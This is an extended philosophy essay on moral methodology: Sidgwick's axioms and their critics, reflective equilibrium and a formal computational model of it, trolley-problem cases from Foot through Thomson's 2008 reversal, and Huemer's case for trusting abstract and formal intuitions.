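Hurka argues that Sidgwick treated common-sense rules unfairly by tending to read them as claims about what is right all things considered. On that reading, "keep your promises" and "help people in danger" contradict each other whenever someone cannot do both, so at least one needs an exception. They don't contradict each other if they state prima facie duties in Ross's sense.

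Hurka also objects to how Sidgwick used the exceptions. People do consider consequences when they decide whether a promise still binds, but it does not follow that they care about nothing else.

These points address the charge of inconsistency better than the charge of vagueness. Calling the duty to keep promises prima facie does not help anyone decide whether a promise to a dead person still binds, and Skelton notes that Ross left such questions to judgement.

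Hurka's criticism of the axioms is more serious. The axiom of benevolence could mean that, other things equal, people ought to promote the good of others. Nearly everyone accepts this, and beneficence is on Ross's own list of duties. But a promise can sometimes outweigh a duty of this kind, so utilitarianism does not follow. The axiom could instead mean that people ought, all things considered, to do whatever produces the most good. Utilitarianism then follows if we add that only happiness is good, but Ross and many others deny the axiom in this form, so it does not meet the fourth condition. Sidgwick relied on the first reading to claim agreement and the second to derive utilitarianism, though he did not allow common-sense rules to be read as holding only when other things are equal.

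Sidgwick might answer that he never relied on benevolence alone, since he had also eliminated its rivals. But he eliminated them largely for being imprecise, and he admitted that his own axioms are too abstract to show what to do in any particular case. The best defence Skelton can find is that the axioms at least point to a method, comparing amounts of happiness. Skelton does not think this is enough, because Sidgwick conceded that such comparisons are often very uncertain.

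### Self-interest and the general good

Skelton describes Bloggs, who has medicine that would spare him a few months of mild pain. He has promised it to Jones, who has a much worse form of the same illness and cannot punish Bloggs for keeping it. Utilitarianism requires Bloggs to give Jones the medicine, and rational egoism requires him to keep it.

Sidgwick could not bring himself to reject either view. He was convinced that he ought to give up his own happiness when this would add more to the happiness of others, but also that doing so would be irrational unless he eventually got an equal amount back. He wrote in the preface to the second edition that he held both principles equally strongly. He thought the distinction between one person and another was fundamental, and did not see how anyone could prove that it should not affect a person's ultimate aims.

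He looked for ways to make the two principles agree in practice. If Bloggs were fond enough of Jones, giving the medicine away might make him happier, but Sidgwick doubted that many people had enough sympathy for strangers to make dying for them in their own interest. A God who rewarded sacrifice would remove the conflict, but Sidgwick had no intuition that such rewards existed. He helped found the Society for Psychical Research, partly in the hope of finding evidence of life after death, but he found none.

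Sidgwick's third condition implies that when two intuitions conflict, at least one of them contains an error. He did not know which of these two was mistaken, and he conceded that the contradiction seemed to make the apparent intuitions behind them illusory. If each principle is supposed to settle what to do all things considered, then neither has the highest certainty by his own standard. Egoism in that form also does badly on the fourth condition, because Joseph Butler and Clarke, whom he cited in its support, held at most that a person's own happiness matters, not that it is all that matters.

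Skelton thinks Sidgwick should have read both principles as holding only when other things are equal. Bloggs then has a reason to promote his own good and a reason to promote everyone's. These are consistent, but he has no strict rule for ranking them. This is a sensible way out of the contradiction, but it creates a problem for the case against common-sense morality. If Bloggs can have two basic reasons without an exact way to weigh them, then being unable to weigh his promise to Jones exactly does not show that the promise isn't a third basic reason.

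## Reflective equilibrium: adjusting judgements and principles to each other

In reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts moral judgements and principles to each other until they agree, and any of them can be revised. Ross and Sidgwick, by contrast, both thought that some moral claims are secure before anyone builds a theory. For Ross these were the main convictions of thoughtful people, and for Sidgwick they were a few abstract axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers use it even more often than they endorse it.

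### From induction to justice

*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun 2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman argued that people justify rules of inference by testing them against the inferences they accept, and vice versa. Take the rule that whatever has happened every day so far will happen tomorrow. It supports the inference that the sun will rise, but a ninety-year-old who kept applying it could also conclude that they will never die, so the rule needs narrowing. In other cases people should reject the inference and keep the rule. A gambler who expects black after a long run of reds, for example, should give up that expectation and keep the rules of probability. Goodman admitted that this procedure is circular, but thought the circle was virtuous.

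John Rawls brought the idea into ethics and named it. In a 1951 paper, "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics", he wanted the judgements to come from competent moral judges. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) explain in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* that he counted any adult with intellectual integrity and some basic education as competent. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he no longer mentioned competent judges and asked only for considered judgements (informed, calm, disinterested and confident) from people who want to reach the right answer. He later compared the conditions for such judgements with those we try to create for judges and referees.

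In 1979 Norman Daniels described the fullest version of the method as a search for agreement between considered judgements, principles and background theories. The background theories can cover anything that bears on the principles, such as what people are like or how societies work.

### Lying to save a life

Suppose Nora holds these judgements about lying:

- It is wrong to lie to a bank to get a loan.
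- It is wrong to lie to a friend to get out of helping them move house.
- It is permissible to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding.
- It was permissible for Nora to tell her landlord that the window was already broken when she moved in.

She was also brought up to think that lying is always wrong, but she has never decided whether she believes it.

Nora first sets aside the judgements she made in bad conditions. These include her judgement about lying to her landlord, since telling the truth would have cost her the deposit. The claim that lying is always wrong isn't one of her considered judgements either, because she isn't confident of it. Its generality doesn't rule it out, since Rawls allowed considered judgements at every level, from single cases to first principles.

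She can still test the claim as a principle. It accounts for her verdicts about the bank and the friend, but it contradicts her verdict about the murderer. She could keep the principle and decide that lying to the murderer is wrong, as Kant did in a notorious 1797 essay. But she is much surer of her original verdict than of the principle, so she changes the principle to "lying is wrong except to save a life".

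The new principle permits a kind of lie that Nora had not considered. A man lies about his father's symptoms to move him up the queue for a liver transplant. The lie saves the father's life, but another patient dies, and Nora thinks the lie is wrong. She changes the principle again, to "lying is wrong except to stop someone from committing a serious wrong". This forbids the lie about the transplant, but it also forbids a surgeon from telling a frightened patient that a life-saving operation is safer than it is. Nora had vaguely thought of such lies as kind. This time she finds the principle more convincing than her judgement about the case, so she gives up the judgement.

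Her principle and her judgements now agree. If she stops here, she has reached what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium, in which a person finds principles that match their initial judgements with only minor corrections. These principles describe the person's moral outlook neatly, but that outlook may consist largely of prejudices.

Rawls and Daniels therefore favoured a wide equilibrium. To reach one, Nora has to compare her principle with its rivals, including utilitarianism and Ross's prima facie duty not to lie, and consider the arguments for and against each. She also has to ask how the principle fits her other beliefs. She might accept a theory on which people are entitled to make their own decisions and lies are wrong because they interfere with those decisions. That would explain why the surgeon may not lie, and why the murderer cannot complain of being lied to, since nobody is entitled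 to decide whether to kill an innocent person. She has to consider the relevant facts too. If frightened patients nearly always consent when surgeons tell them the truth, lying to them hardly ever saves a life.

Nobody can fully reach a wide equilibrium, because that would require considering every principle and every argument. Rawls accepted this. He compared his theory of justice with a few familiar rivals and claimed only that this moved us closer to the ideal.

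### Background theories need support of their own

Suppose Nora believes that people are entitled to make their own decisions only because it explains why surgeons should not lie to patients. Then this theory adds nothing to the case for her principle, because its only support is a judgement she had already counted in the principle's favour. Daniels required background theories to have some support independent of the judgements the principles are meant to match. Nora's theory would meet this requirement if she also had reasons for it unrelated to lying, such as her beliefs about voting or marriage.

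The circle can be harder to spot. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice to that effect. They then cite two background theories that together imply the principle: nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and nobody is really responsible for their choices. But if the person believes the second theory only because they think nobody should be very badly off, the argument is circular.

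Michael DePaul objected that the requirement is unnecessary, since someone who invents background theories to suit their moral judgements isn't following the method. That may be so, but an honest person can still find a principle that fits by accident. If all the permissible lies Nora has thought about happened to be lies to strangers, "lie only to strangers" would fit her judgements. DePaul's remedy was to consider more cases, which would probably show that this principle is wrong. A theory of why lying is wrong would show this too, by explaining why it makes no difference whether the liar knows the victim. There seems to be no reason not to use both.

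### Provisional fixed points

Some judgements are so firm that people expect any acceptable theory to fit them. Rawls's examples include the convictions that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and he quoted Lincoln's remark that if slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong. He called such convictions "provisional fixed points" because a person could in principle give them up.

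Daniels gave an example of a firmly held moral judgement, that it is wrong to inflict pain gratuitously. Some philosophers treat this as a necessary truth because they can hardly imagine denying it. Daniels thought he could explain why people hold it so firmly without supposing that it could never be revised. To give it up, people would need a vastly different set of beliefs that they found more acceptable overall, and perhaps they would have to be quite unlike the people we know. Ross would have said that people simply know that inflicting such pain is wrong, but in practice both he and Daniels would reject a theory that permitted it.

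Philosophers disagree about how much weight a judgement should have just because someone started with it. Catherine Elgin holds that people should not give up initial commitments without a reason, because otherwise they could make their beliefs agree by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. DePaul allows a person to end up with beliefs almost entirely different from their initial ones, as sometimes happens after reading Marx or Nietzsche. Rawls also allowed for radical change. The difference is smaller than it looks, since Elgin accepts that new considerations sometimes defeat old commitments.

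### Whether to filter the judgements at all

The conditions for considered judgements are meant to remove obvious sources of error, and they worked well on Nora's judgement about her landlord. But Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue that moral philosophers should drop them. When homosexuality was widely regarded as a sin, someone who disagreed might well have been hesitant, and the demand for confidence would have excluded their judgement. The demand for calm would exclude an angry judgement that alerts someone to an injustice they cannot yet describe. A victim of discrimination also has a personal stake in the judgement that discrimination is wrong. Rechnitzer and Schmidt think a charitable reading of Rawls would let that judgement in, provided the victim would also accept it if they weren't personally affected. But they see no reason to require this check before the judgement enters the discussion.

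They still treat self-interest and anger as relevant. Nora can include her judgement about the landlord and then count her lost deposit as a reason to doubt it. She would reach the same result as if she had filtered the judgement out, but only after considering it. They leave open whether a filter might be useful to people who are short of time.

The argument is convincing for isolated judgements but less reassuring about someone like the slaveholder, whose many self-serving judgements support one another. Rechnitzer and Schmidt say that several commitments with little credibility can together outweigh one with a lot. They see this as a way for tentative new ideas to overcome an established prejudice, but a group of prejudices could outweigh a good idea in the same way. Without a filter, correcting the slaveholder's judgements depends on whether he is later willing to count his own interest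 against them.

### A formal model

Critics have long complained that "equilibrium" and "agreement" are metaphors. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, responded with a model that a computer can run. It consists of a fixed list of sentences on some topic and a record of which sentences imply which. A person's state is the set of sentences they accept, called commitments, plus a theory, which is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. Three measures determine how good a state is:

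- Fit = 1 − (d/N)². N is the number of sentences on the list, not counting their negations. To calculate d, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the person has no view.
- Systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)². Here p is the number of principles in the theory and m is the number of sentences it implies, including the principles themselves. A theory with a single principle scores 1.
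- Faithfulness = 1 − (k/N)². Here k is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. Adding new ones costs nothing.

The total score is a weighted average of the three. The person first picks the theory that gives the highest total with their current commitments, then picks the commitments that give the highest total with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues proved that this process always ends and never lowers the score.

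This example needs only four sentences. It has the same logical structure as a trolley example in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) and uses the same weights: 0.55 for fit, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Three of the sentences are Nora's starting verdicts about the bank, the friend and the murderer. The fourth is "lying is always wrong", on which she has no view. It implies the first two verdicts and contradicts the third.

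Given her current commitments, the best theory is that lying is always wrong. It contradicts one of her commitments, which adds 1 to d, and it implies one sentence on which she has no view, the theory itself, which adds 0.3. Fit is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. The other two measures are 1, so the total is 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 + 0.10, or 0.942.

Next, Nora accepts the principle and decides that lying to the murderer is wrong, which raises fit to 1. She has reversed one of her initial commitments, so faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/4)², or 0.938, but the total rises to 0.994. No further change would improve the total. She could instead have kept all three verdicts and treated each as a separate principle, but that theory is less systematic.

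| Nora's theory | Lying to the murderer | Fit | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is always wrong | permissible | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Lying is always wrong | wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| Three separate verdicts | permissible | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |

In the model Nora ends up agreeing with Kant, whereas in the earlier example she kept her verdict and changed the principle. One reason is that the outcome depends heavily on which principles somebody has thought of, and the list did not include the amended one. If we add "lying is wrong except to save a life" as a fifth sentence, she can accept it, keep all her verdicts and score a perfect 1.

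The other reason is that the model doesn't represent degrees of confidence. Nora was much surer about the murderer than about the principle, but the model counts them equally. Beisbart and colleagues call this an obvious limitation and say that adding weights for confidence would be straightforward. They also acknowledge that the model doesn't account for how complicated a principle is. "Lying is wrong except to save a life or on a Tuesday" would count as one principle, just like "lying is always wrong". Their solution is to leave complicated principles off the list, but then someone has to decide which principles are too complicated.

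### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues tried the model on a list of seven sentences. In one example, the initial commitments fitted two incompatible principles equally well, so there were two best outcomes, and a random tie-break determined which one the process reached. They then ran the model from 500 random starting points. In 95% of the runs, the process ended in a state with the highest possible score, and in 75% of those, the theory implied all the person's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. This is good evidence that step-by-step adjustment usually finds a highest-scoring state, but not that the commitments in that state are true, because the score does not measure truth.

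The weights also matter to an old dispute about whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative. In the model, the method is more conservative the more weight faithfulness has. Nora's three separate verdicts would rank above the conversion to Kant's view only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity. Beisbart and colleagues conclude that much of the debate was premature, because nobody had specified the weights.

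Freivogel used the model to test whether people with different starting points end up agreeing. The main set of simulations covered 13,000 randomly generated patterns of implication, with two sets of initial commitments for each. The process increased agreement but did not lead to a single outcome. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view, but not just any view.

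Two other studies are less encouraging. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) uses a different model, in which every member of a community is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but finds it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. This is compatible with Freivogel's result, since people's views can move closer together and still settle into many different equilibria. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compares the original model with three variants. The results depend so much on details such as the weights and the length of the list that the paper draws no general conclusion about how well any of the models performs.

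Freivogel's sentences were also variables without content. Real people start with many of the same moral judgements, which should make agreement easier, but some of these shared judgements may be mistaken.

### The person who would kill at random

In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone who judges that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. This person is calm, informed, disinterested and confident, so the judgement meets Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement. The person then adjusts all their other beliefs to fit it and reaches reflective equilibrium. Even so, they are surely not justified in believing that they ought to kill at random.

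Kelly and McGrath contrasted this with biology, where a researcher who starts with baseless assumptions about fruit flies but uses the best scientific methods will eventually have to give up those assumptions. They concluded that the judgements a moral philosopher starts from need some credibility of their own, as Richard Brandt had also argued. But reflective equilibrium does not explain what makes some starting points more credible than others, which then becomes the interesting question.

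Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that Kelly and McGrath pay too much attention to the starting point and too little to the process. A wide equilibrium requires more than consistent beliefs. Someone who starts from the judgement that random killing is required would need systematic principles that explain why, background theories that support those principles, and answers to the arguments on the other side. Many of those arguments rest on premises that people firmly accept, such as the Golden Rule or human rights. It is hard to think of even one argument for random killing with plausible premises. If the judgement survived all this, we would have an explanation of why it had seemed absurd, as physicists can explain why some very strange principles are true.

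This is a good reply as long as the killer's other beliefs are fairly normal, because then one bizarre judgement is weighed against hundreds of sensible ones. But Kelly and McGrath can change the example so that the other beliefs are bizarre too. The Golden Rule will not persuade someone who finds it unappealing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, principles and theories affect the equilibrium only if the person comes to accept them. The formal model illustrates the problem. Its scores depend only on which sentences imply which, so replacing Nora's sentences with claims about random killing that have the same logical relations would leave every score unchanged.

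Rechnitzer and Schmidt accept the consequence. They say that if the judgement really were part of an adequately wide equilibrium, it would be reasonable for that person to hold it, though everyone else could reach a different equilibrium and act accordingly. Many people will find this hard to believe. But T. M. Scanlon, who also defends the method, holds that we can agree that someone has searched conscientiously for an equilibrium and still deny that they are justified in accepting the principles they found.

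Scanlon's position is more plausible, but it brings him close to Kelly and McGrath's view. If careful use of the method does not guarantee justification, then justification must also depend on something else, and the quality of the initial judgements is an obvious candidate. Kelly and McGrath have a strong case that reflective equilibrium cannot correct someone whose moral beliefs are thoroughly bad, but it may still be a good way for the rest of us to correct our mistakes. The comparison with biology may also give science too much credit. The philosopher Carl Knight points out that someone unshakeably committed to creationism could follow scientific procedures and still reach unreasonable conclusions.

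### More than one equilibrium

A more ordinary problem is that sensible people may reach different equilibria. Suppose Nora's brother also thinks it permissible to lie to the murderer, but is more impressed than she is by the simplicity of "lying is always wrong", so he keeps the principle and gives up the judgement. They have considered the same arguments, and each has beliefs that fit together. If being in equilibrium justifies a moral belief, each seems justified in denying what the other believes.

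Scanlon advises finding out where Nora and her brother diverged. They may have begun with different judgements, considered different principles, or later made a different choice. At each point, Nora can ask whether her decision was better or whether she should now change it. Wide equilibrium gives her a reason to do this anyway, since she is supposed to consider the alternatives that other competent people accept. Sometimes this will end the disagreement, for example if her brother had never thought of adding an exception to the principle.

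But the disagreement might persist. Scanlon says that the two views would then be equally justified, and that this is pluralism rather than relativism, because it can be an objective fact that two views are equally well supported. He is right about this, since two detectives can have equally good evidence for different suspects even though only one suspect is guilty. Equal justification is still uncomfortable for Nora if the murderer is at her door. Sidgwick would add that she should be less sure of her view once she learns that someone equally competent rejects it, and this advice is compatible with the idea of equilibrium.

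One person can also reach more than one equilibrium. Nora's judgements may change over the years while the facts stay the same, or two sets of principles may fit her judgements equally well after different revisions. Rawls admitted that the order of reflection might affect the result, but he set the question aside, describing the method as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. This limits the method for people who do believe in such truths, since at most one of two conflicting equilibria can be entirely correct. It can still support their moral beliefs without proving them.

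Some philosophers have proposed public versions of the method that use the judgements of many people.

### Whether it is a method at all

Peter Singer wrote in 2005 that wide reflective equilibrium is "close to vacuous". He had argued that many judgements about cases are emotional responses left over from evolution and deserve little trust. Defenders of the method answered that psychology and evolutionary theory are background theories, so anyone convinced by his argument can revise their judgements accordingly. Singer objected that a method that can accommodate every criticism in this way hardly limits what people may conclude.

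Joseph Raz had made a similar point in 1982. He said that if wide equilibrium means considering every relevant argument and theory, it is ordinary philosophical argument and not a distinct method. In a 2015 paper, Tristram McPherson called reflective equilibrium methodologically irrelevant. Two philosophers who disagree about whether to trust intuitions about cases can both claim to be seeking equilibrium, so telling them to seek it does not help settle their dispute.

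Scanlon thinks the charge that reflective equilibrium is empty is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds. The method considers judgements and principles of every kind on equal terms, so nobody may declare in advance that one class of claims is justified on some other basis, or exclude a class of considered judgements from the start. On the face of it, this rules out treating Sidgwick's axioms as certain before the comparison begins. It also rules out, at least as a starting point, Singer's 1974 suggestion that we forget all our particular moral judgements.

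Singer could, however, reach the same view through reflective equilibrium. He could start with every judgement, present his argument about evolution, and persuade people to reject their judgements about cases one after another. The method excludes his view as a starting rule but allows it as a conclusion. So Scanlon has shown that the method has some content, but McPherson is right that it leaves the main disputes open. It has even less content if Rechnitzer and Schmidt are right to drop Rawls's filter.

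*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) illustrates both points. Brophy suggests that companies use the method to set the values of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers sometimes train these models with a written list of principles, and Brophy argues that problem cases should be able to change the principles as well as the model's behaviour. The list is then open to revision, but developers still aren't told when to change it and when to correct the model. Brophy stresses that the models do not reflect or hold moral beliefs, so the people who design them would have to do the reflecting. The argument rests on an analogy between reflective equilibrium and the training of models, which cannot show that the resulting values would be correct or that models would follow them more reliably.

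The formal model has more definite content. Once somebody supplies the list of sentences, the implications and the weights, a computer can work out which states score highest. But philosophers who disagree about ethics would often disagree about those inputs too. A utilitarian might give more weight to systematicity, while Ross, who cared more about loyalty to the facts than about symmetry, would presumably give it less. The model makes it easier to see what they disagree about, but they would need further arguments to defend their weights.

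## Judgements about cases against judgements about principles

Reflective equilibrium allows a person to revise either a principle or a judgement about a case when the two conflict, but it does not specify which to revise in most cases. Some philosophers mostly trust judgements about cases and give up principles that cannot accommodate them. Others think that if a principle still seems true after careful thought, we should keep it and reject the conflicting judgement.

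### Changing one feature at a time

In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) compares imaginary cases to scientific experiments. To choose between two theories, a philosopher constructs a case in which one implies that an act is permissible and the other that it is not, then asks which verdict seems right. The cases look artificial because they are designed to distinguish between theories. Some people recommend thinking less about such dilemmas and more about how to avoid them in real life. Kamm replies that this would not help anyone choose between theories.

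The trolley cases began with Philippa Foot. She asked why the driver of a runaway trolley may steer it away from five people and towards one, when a doctor may not kill a healthy person to get organs for five patients. She answered that the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few as possible. A doctor who refuses to operate lets five people die but kills nobody, and Foot held that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save.

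In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) tested this answer by changing who acts. Suppose the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die, as the doctor does, so on Foot's account he must leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he may throw it. She also imagined that the five patients need organs because the doctor poisoned them, hoping to inherit their money. If they die, he will have killed five people, but he still may not cut up a healthy visitor to save them.

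Foot could reply that the poisoning is in the past, whereas the driver has to choose between two killings now. Kamm therefore imagines a driver who can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge into its path. This driver also has to choose between killing five and killing one, yet toppling the man seems as bad as taking the organs. Since the driver only presses a button, physically pushing the man can't be what makes this seem wrong, just as in the case of the lever that opens the trap door.

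### The loop case

A natural suggestion is that the doctor uses his victim and the bystander at the switch does not. Thomson proposed testing for this by supposing that the one person vanishes just before anyone acts. The bystander could still save the five by turning the trolley, but the doctor would have no organs to transplant.

Thomson then added some track so that the side track loops back towards the five. They survive only because the man on the side track is heavy enough to stop the trolley. Without him, turning the trolley would save nobody, so the bystander needs his body as much as the doctor needs the healthy visitor's. Thomson noticed that some people feel more uncomfortable about turning the trolley here, but she still thought it permissible, because she thought a bit of extra track could not make a major moral difference. If she was right, the fact that the doctor uses his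 victim cannot explain why operating is wrong.

But Thomson reached this verdict by using a general claim about what matters to override a reaction to the case. Someone who thinks that using people is wrong can answer that the extra track does matter, because the man's body is then what saves the five, whereas without the loop his death would be a side effect.

The unpublished paper *Thomson's Turn, Dual Process Theories of Moral Judgment* reports surveys by John Mikhail which suggest that the public is divided about the loop case. When a heavy weight behind the man would stop the trolley, 62% of respondents thought it permissible to turn the trolley. When only the man's body could stop it, 48% thought so. The figure for the ordinary switch case is between 85% and 95%. The loop verdict is therefore much weaker evidence than the verdicts that started the discussion.

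Thomson had a better argument against the suggestion about using people. A hospital ceiling is about to fall on five patients, and the pump that would hold it up releases lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. Running the pump seems wrong, although it doesn't use the sixth patient. But if lethal fumes were already drifting towards the five, diverting them towards the one would seem permissible.

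Thomson's own explanation was that people may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, provided that the means of redirecting it do not themselves infringe the victim's rights. Toppling a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. Thomson called it "a datum" that toppling him infringes his rights, which a theory of rights has to explain but does not have to prove. She admitted that it was not clear to her why there should be a special permission to redirect threats, but the permission fitted the verdicts and seemed plausible to her.

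### Thomson's change of mind

In 2008 Thomson withdrew her verdict about the switch. In her new argument, the bystander has a third option, turning the trolley onto a track where it would kill him. As Kamm reports it, someone who wants to do a good deed and can bear the loss it requires may not impose that loss on somebody else, other things equal. So the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman. He also does not have to give up his own life, so he may do nothing.

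Thomson then removed the third option. She argued that a bystander who would not have sacrificed himself is not entitled to volunteer the workman, and that one who would have cannot assume the workman is equally generous. She concluded that it is wrong to throw the switch in the original case too, and that Foot had been right.

The last step is doubtful. Someone who owns a car should not take a neighbour's to drive an injured stranger to hospital merely to keep blood off their own seats. That doesn't make it wrong for someone without a car to take the neighbour's. Likewise, Thomson's principle about burdens applies to people who can bear the burden themselves, and the original bystander can't. Taking a life is obviously more serious than taking a car, but if the argument depends on how serious it is to take a life, the third option adds little.

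Thomson also tried to explain why so many people had gone wrong. She thought that the more drastic the means, the more obvious it is that the agent is wronging the victim, and that throwing a switch is not drastic. *Thomson's Turn* objects that this cannot explain the difference between Mikhail's two loop cases, since the bystander throws a switch in both. Kamm adds that the puzzle would remain even if Thomson were right about bystanders, because the driver may turn the trolley but may not topple a man in front of it.

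In 1985 Thomson used the verdict that a bystander may switch the trolley to reject the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die. In 2008 she gave up the verdict and returned to Foot's explanation. A counterexample is no more reliable than the judgement it relies on, and this judgement had seemed secure for more than twenty years.

### Foundations that can fail

McMahan explains why reversals like Thomson's are compatible with trusting judgements about cases. He thinks we have some reason to hold certain moral beliefs whether or not they fit with our others, and he rejects the view that moral beliefs are justified only by how well they fit together. On that view, a person might have to give up any belief, however compelling, to make the rest more coherent, and could in theory end up rejecting every belief they started with.

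One way to allow for this is to treat intuitions about cases as fallible foundations. Moral knowledge might rest on them even though other considerations sometimes defeat them, just as all our knowledge of the physical world might rest on perception even though some perceptions are illusions.

McMahan describes this option but develops a different one, in which general principles are the foundations and intuitions about cases are fallible evidence of what those principles are. Suppose it seems wrong to kill animals for sport. The deeper principle behind this judgement may be that it is wrong to deprive any individual of future goods without sufficient reason. People discover the principle through the judgement it justifies. McMahan compares this with grammar, where the rules that govern how people speak are hard to discover and state.

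He thinks it would be a mistake to inspect principles directly and trust the ones that seem self-evident, because nobody understands a substantive moral principle without knowing what it requires in particular cases. But he concedes that the principles philosophers have drawn from cases, such as that an agent's intention can affect whether an act is permissible, have little appeal on their own, so they unify the verdicts about cases but give them little independent support.

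### Huemer's case for abstract principles

Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism gives every intuition some initial credit, but he does not trust them all equally. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) argues that several influences distort intuitions. People tend to approve of their own culture's practices, and natural selection may have favoured some moral attitudes whether or not they are correct. Self-interest and strong emotions can also bias people. Courts keep a defendant's relatives off the jury without waiting for proof that they would be unfair, and Huemer thinks we should be similarly cautious about intuitions. People's intuitions also conflict, as they do about the two children, so some of them must be wrong.

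Huemer does not conclude that moral knowledge is impossible. Suppose six witnesses to a robbery report the getaway car's number plate. Two give the same number and the other four give four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the shared number is very probably right, because the chance of two witnesses giving the same wrong number at random is about one in 145 million. Correct intuitions should similarly tend to agree with one another, while distorted ones are skewed in various directions. But the comparison works only if the witnesses have not conferred, and people who grew up in the same culture have influenced one another's intuitions. That is one reason Huemer also wants to screen intuitions for known biases.

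This screening tends to favour abstract claims. "Killing deformed infants is acceptable" provokes a much stronger emotional reaction than "a being has a right to something only if it can desire it". Cultures have detailed rules about whom people may marry, but few have an official position on the general criterion for having rights. Huemer thinks natural selection is also more likely to have shaped attitudes to specific kinds of behaviour than views on abstract principles, because our distant ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning.

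Abstract claims have a weakness of their own, which Huemer calls overgeneralisation. People accept a general claim because it fits the typical examples they think of. One such claim is that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose two assassins, Lefty and Righty, both shoot at an informer. Lefty's bullet arrives first and kills him, but if Lefty had not fired, Righty's bullet would have killed him. Lefty's shot caused the death, even though the man would have died without it. The general claim loses its appeal as soon as one hears this story, and Huemer says that many generalisations in the history of analytic philosophy have failed in the same way.

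He thinks claims of middling generality, such as "adultery is wrong", combine the weaknesses of specific and general claims. They are specific enough for custom and emotion to influence them, and general enough to have exceptions that nobody has considered. Ross's principles about promises and gratitude are in this group. Calling a duty prima facie makes overgeneralisation less likely, but also makes the principle less useful in unusual cases.

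### Transitivity and other formal claims

Huemer puts most trust in what he calls formal intuitions, which restrict ethical theories without implying that anything in particular is good or bad. One is that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. It is hard to see how self-interest, emotion or local custom could have produced this belief. Huemer also thinks it is not a product of overgeneralisation, because people seem to see that it follows from what "better" means rather than inferring it from a few examples.

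His evidence is how people react to apparent counterexamples. Stuart Rachels proposed one that starts with a year of ecstasy. Two years of slightly less intense pleasure seem better, and four years of pleasure slightly less intense than that seem better still. After twenty doublings, the period is longer than a million years, and eventually the pleasure is barely noticeable. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final stage is better than the year of ecstasy, which most people deny. People tend to call this a paradox, but when they hear about Lefty and Righty, they simply give up the claim about causes.

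Reluctance to give up a claim does not prove it, since people are also reluctant to give up prejudices. But the judgement against the final stage depends on appreciating millions of years of faint pleasure, which nobody can do very well. Transitivity does not depend on this, so it seems the safer of the two.

Huemer admits that formal claims cannot produce an ethical theory by themselves. They can, however, create trouble for one. He has used such claims in a controversial argument about population size, and the 2008 paper turns them against a modest form of duty-based ethics. On this view, some ways of harming a person are wrong even if they bring someone else a slightly greater benefit. Suppose two possible acts would both cause harm of this kind, with these effects on the well-being of two people, Ann and Ben:

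| What the agent does | Effect on Ann | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First act only | −1 | +2 |
| Second act only | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

The modest view seems to imply that each act is wrong. According to one of Huemer's formal claims, if doing A is wrong and doing B is wrong, then doing both is wrong. But doing both leaves Ann and Ben better off than doing neither, so it hardly seems wrong. Huemer suggests that we might have to give up deontology, though he leaves other replies open.

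Even a formal claim can be an overgeneralisation if we do not state it carefully. An example is the claim that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, then it is wrong to do both. Suppose a doctor has two drugs that are each poisonous alone but together cure the patient. It is wrong to give only the first and wrong to give only the second, but right to give both. Huemer offers a safer version later in the paper: if it is wrong to do A, and wrong to do B *given that one does A*, then it is wrong to do both. The drug case is not a counterexample to this version, because giving the second drug is not wrong once the patient has had the first.

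A deontologist can then say the same about Ann and Ben. Once the first act has given Ben two units of well-being by harming Ann, an act that takes one back from him and gives Ann two may no longer be a wrongful harm. So Huemer's argument succeeds only if the second harm remains wrong after the first, and whether it does is a substantive moral question, not a formal one.

### Nye's aristocrat

Nye's *Directly Plausible Principles* (2015) gives judgements about cases a smaller role than Huemer does. Nye calls a principle directly plausible if it seems true when considered apart from what it implies and what implies it. For Nye, judgements about cases can suggest principles and help us understand them. But if a principle remains more plausible than its rivals once we fully understand it, conflict with a judgement about a case is never in itself a reason to reject it.

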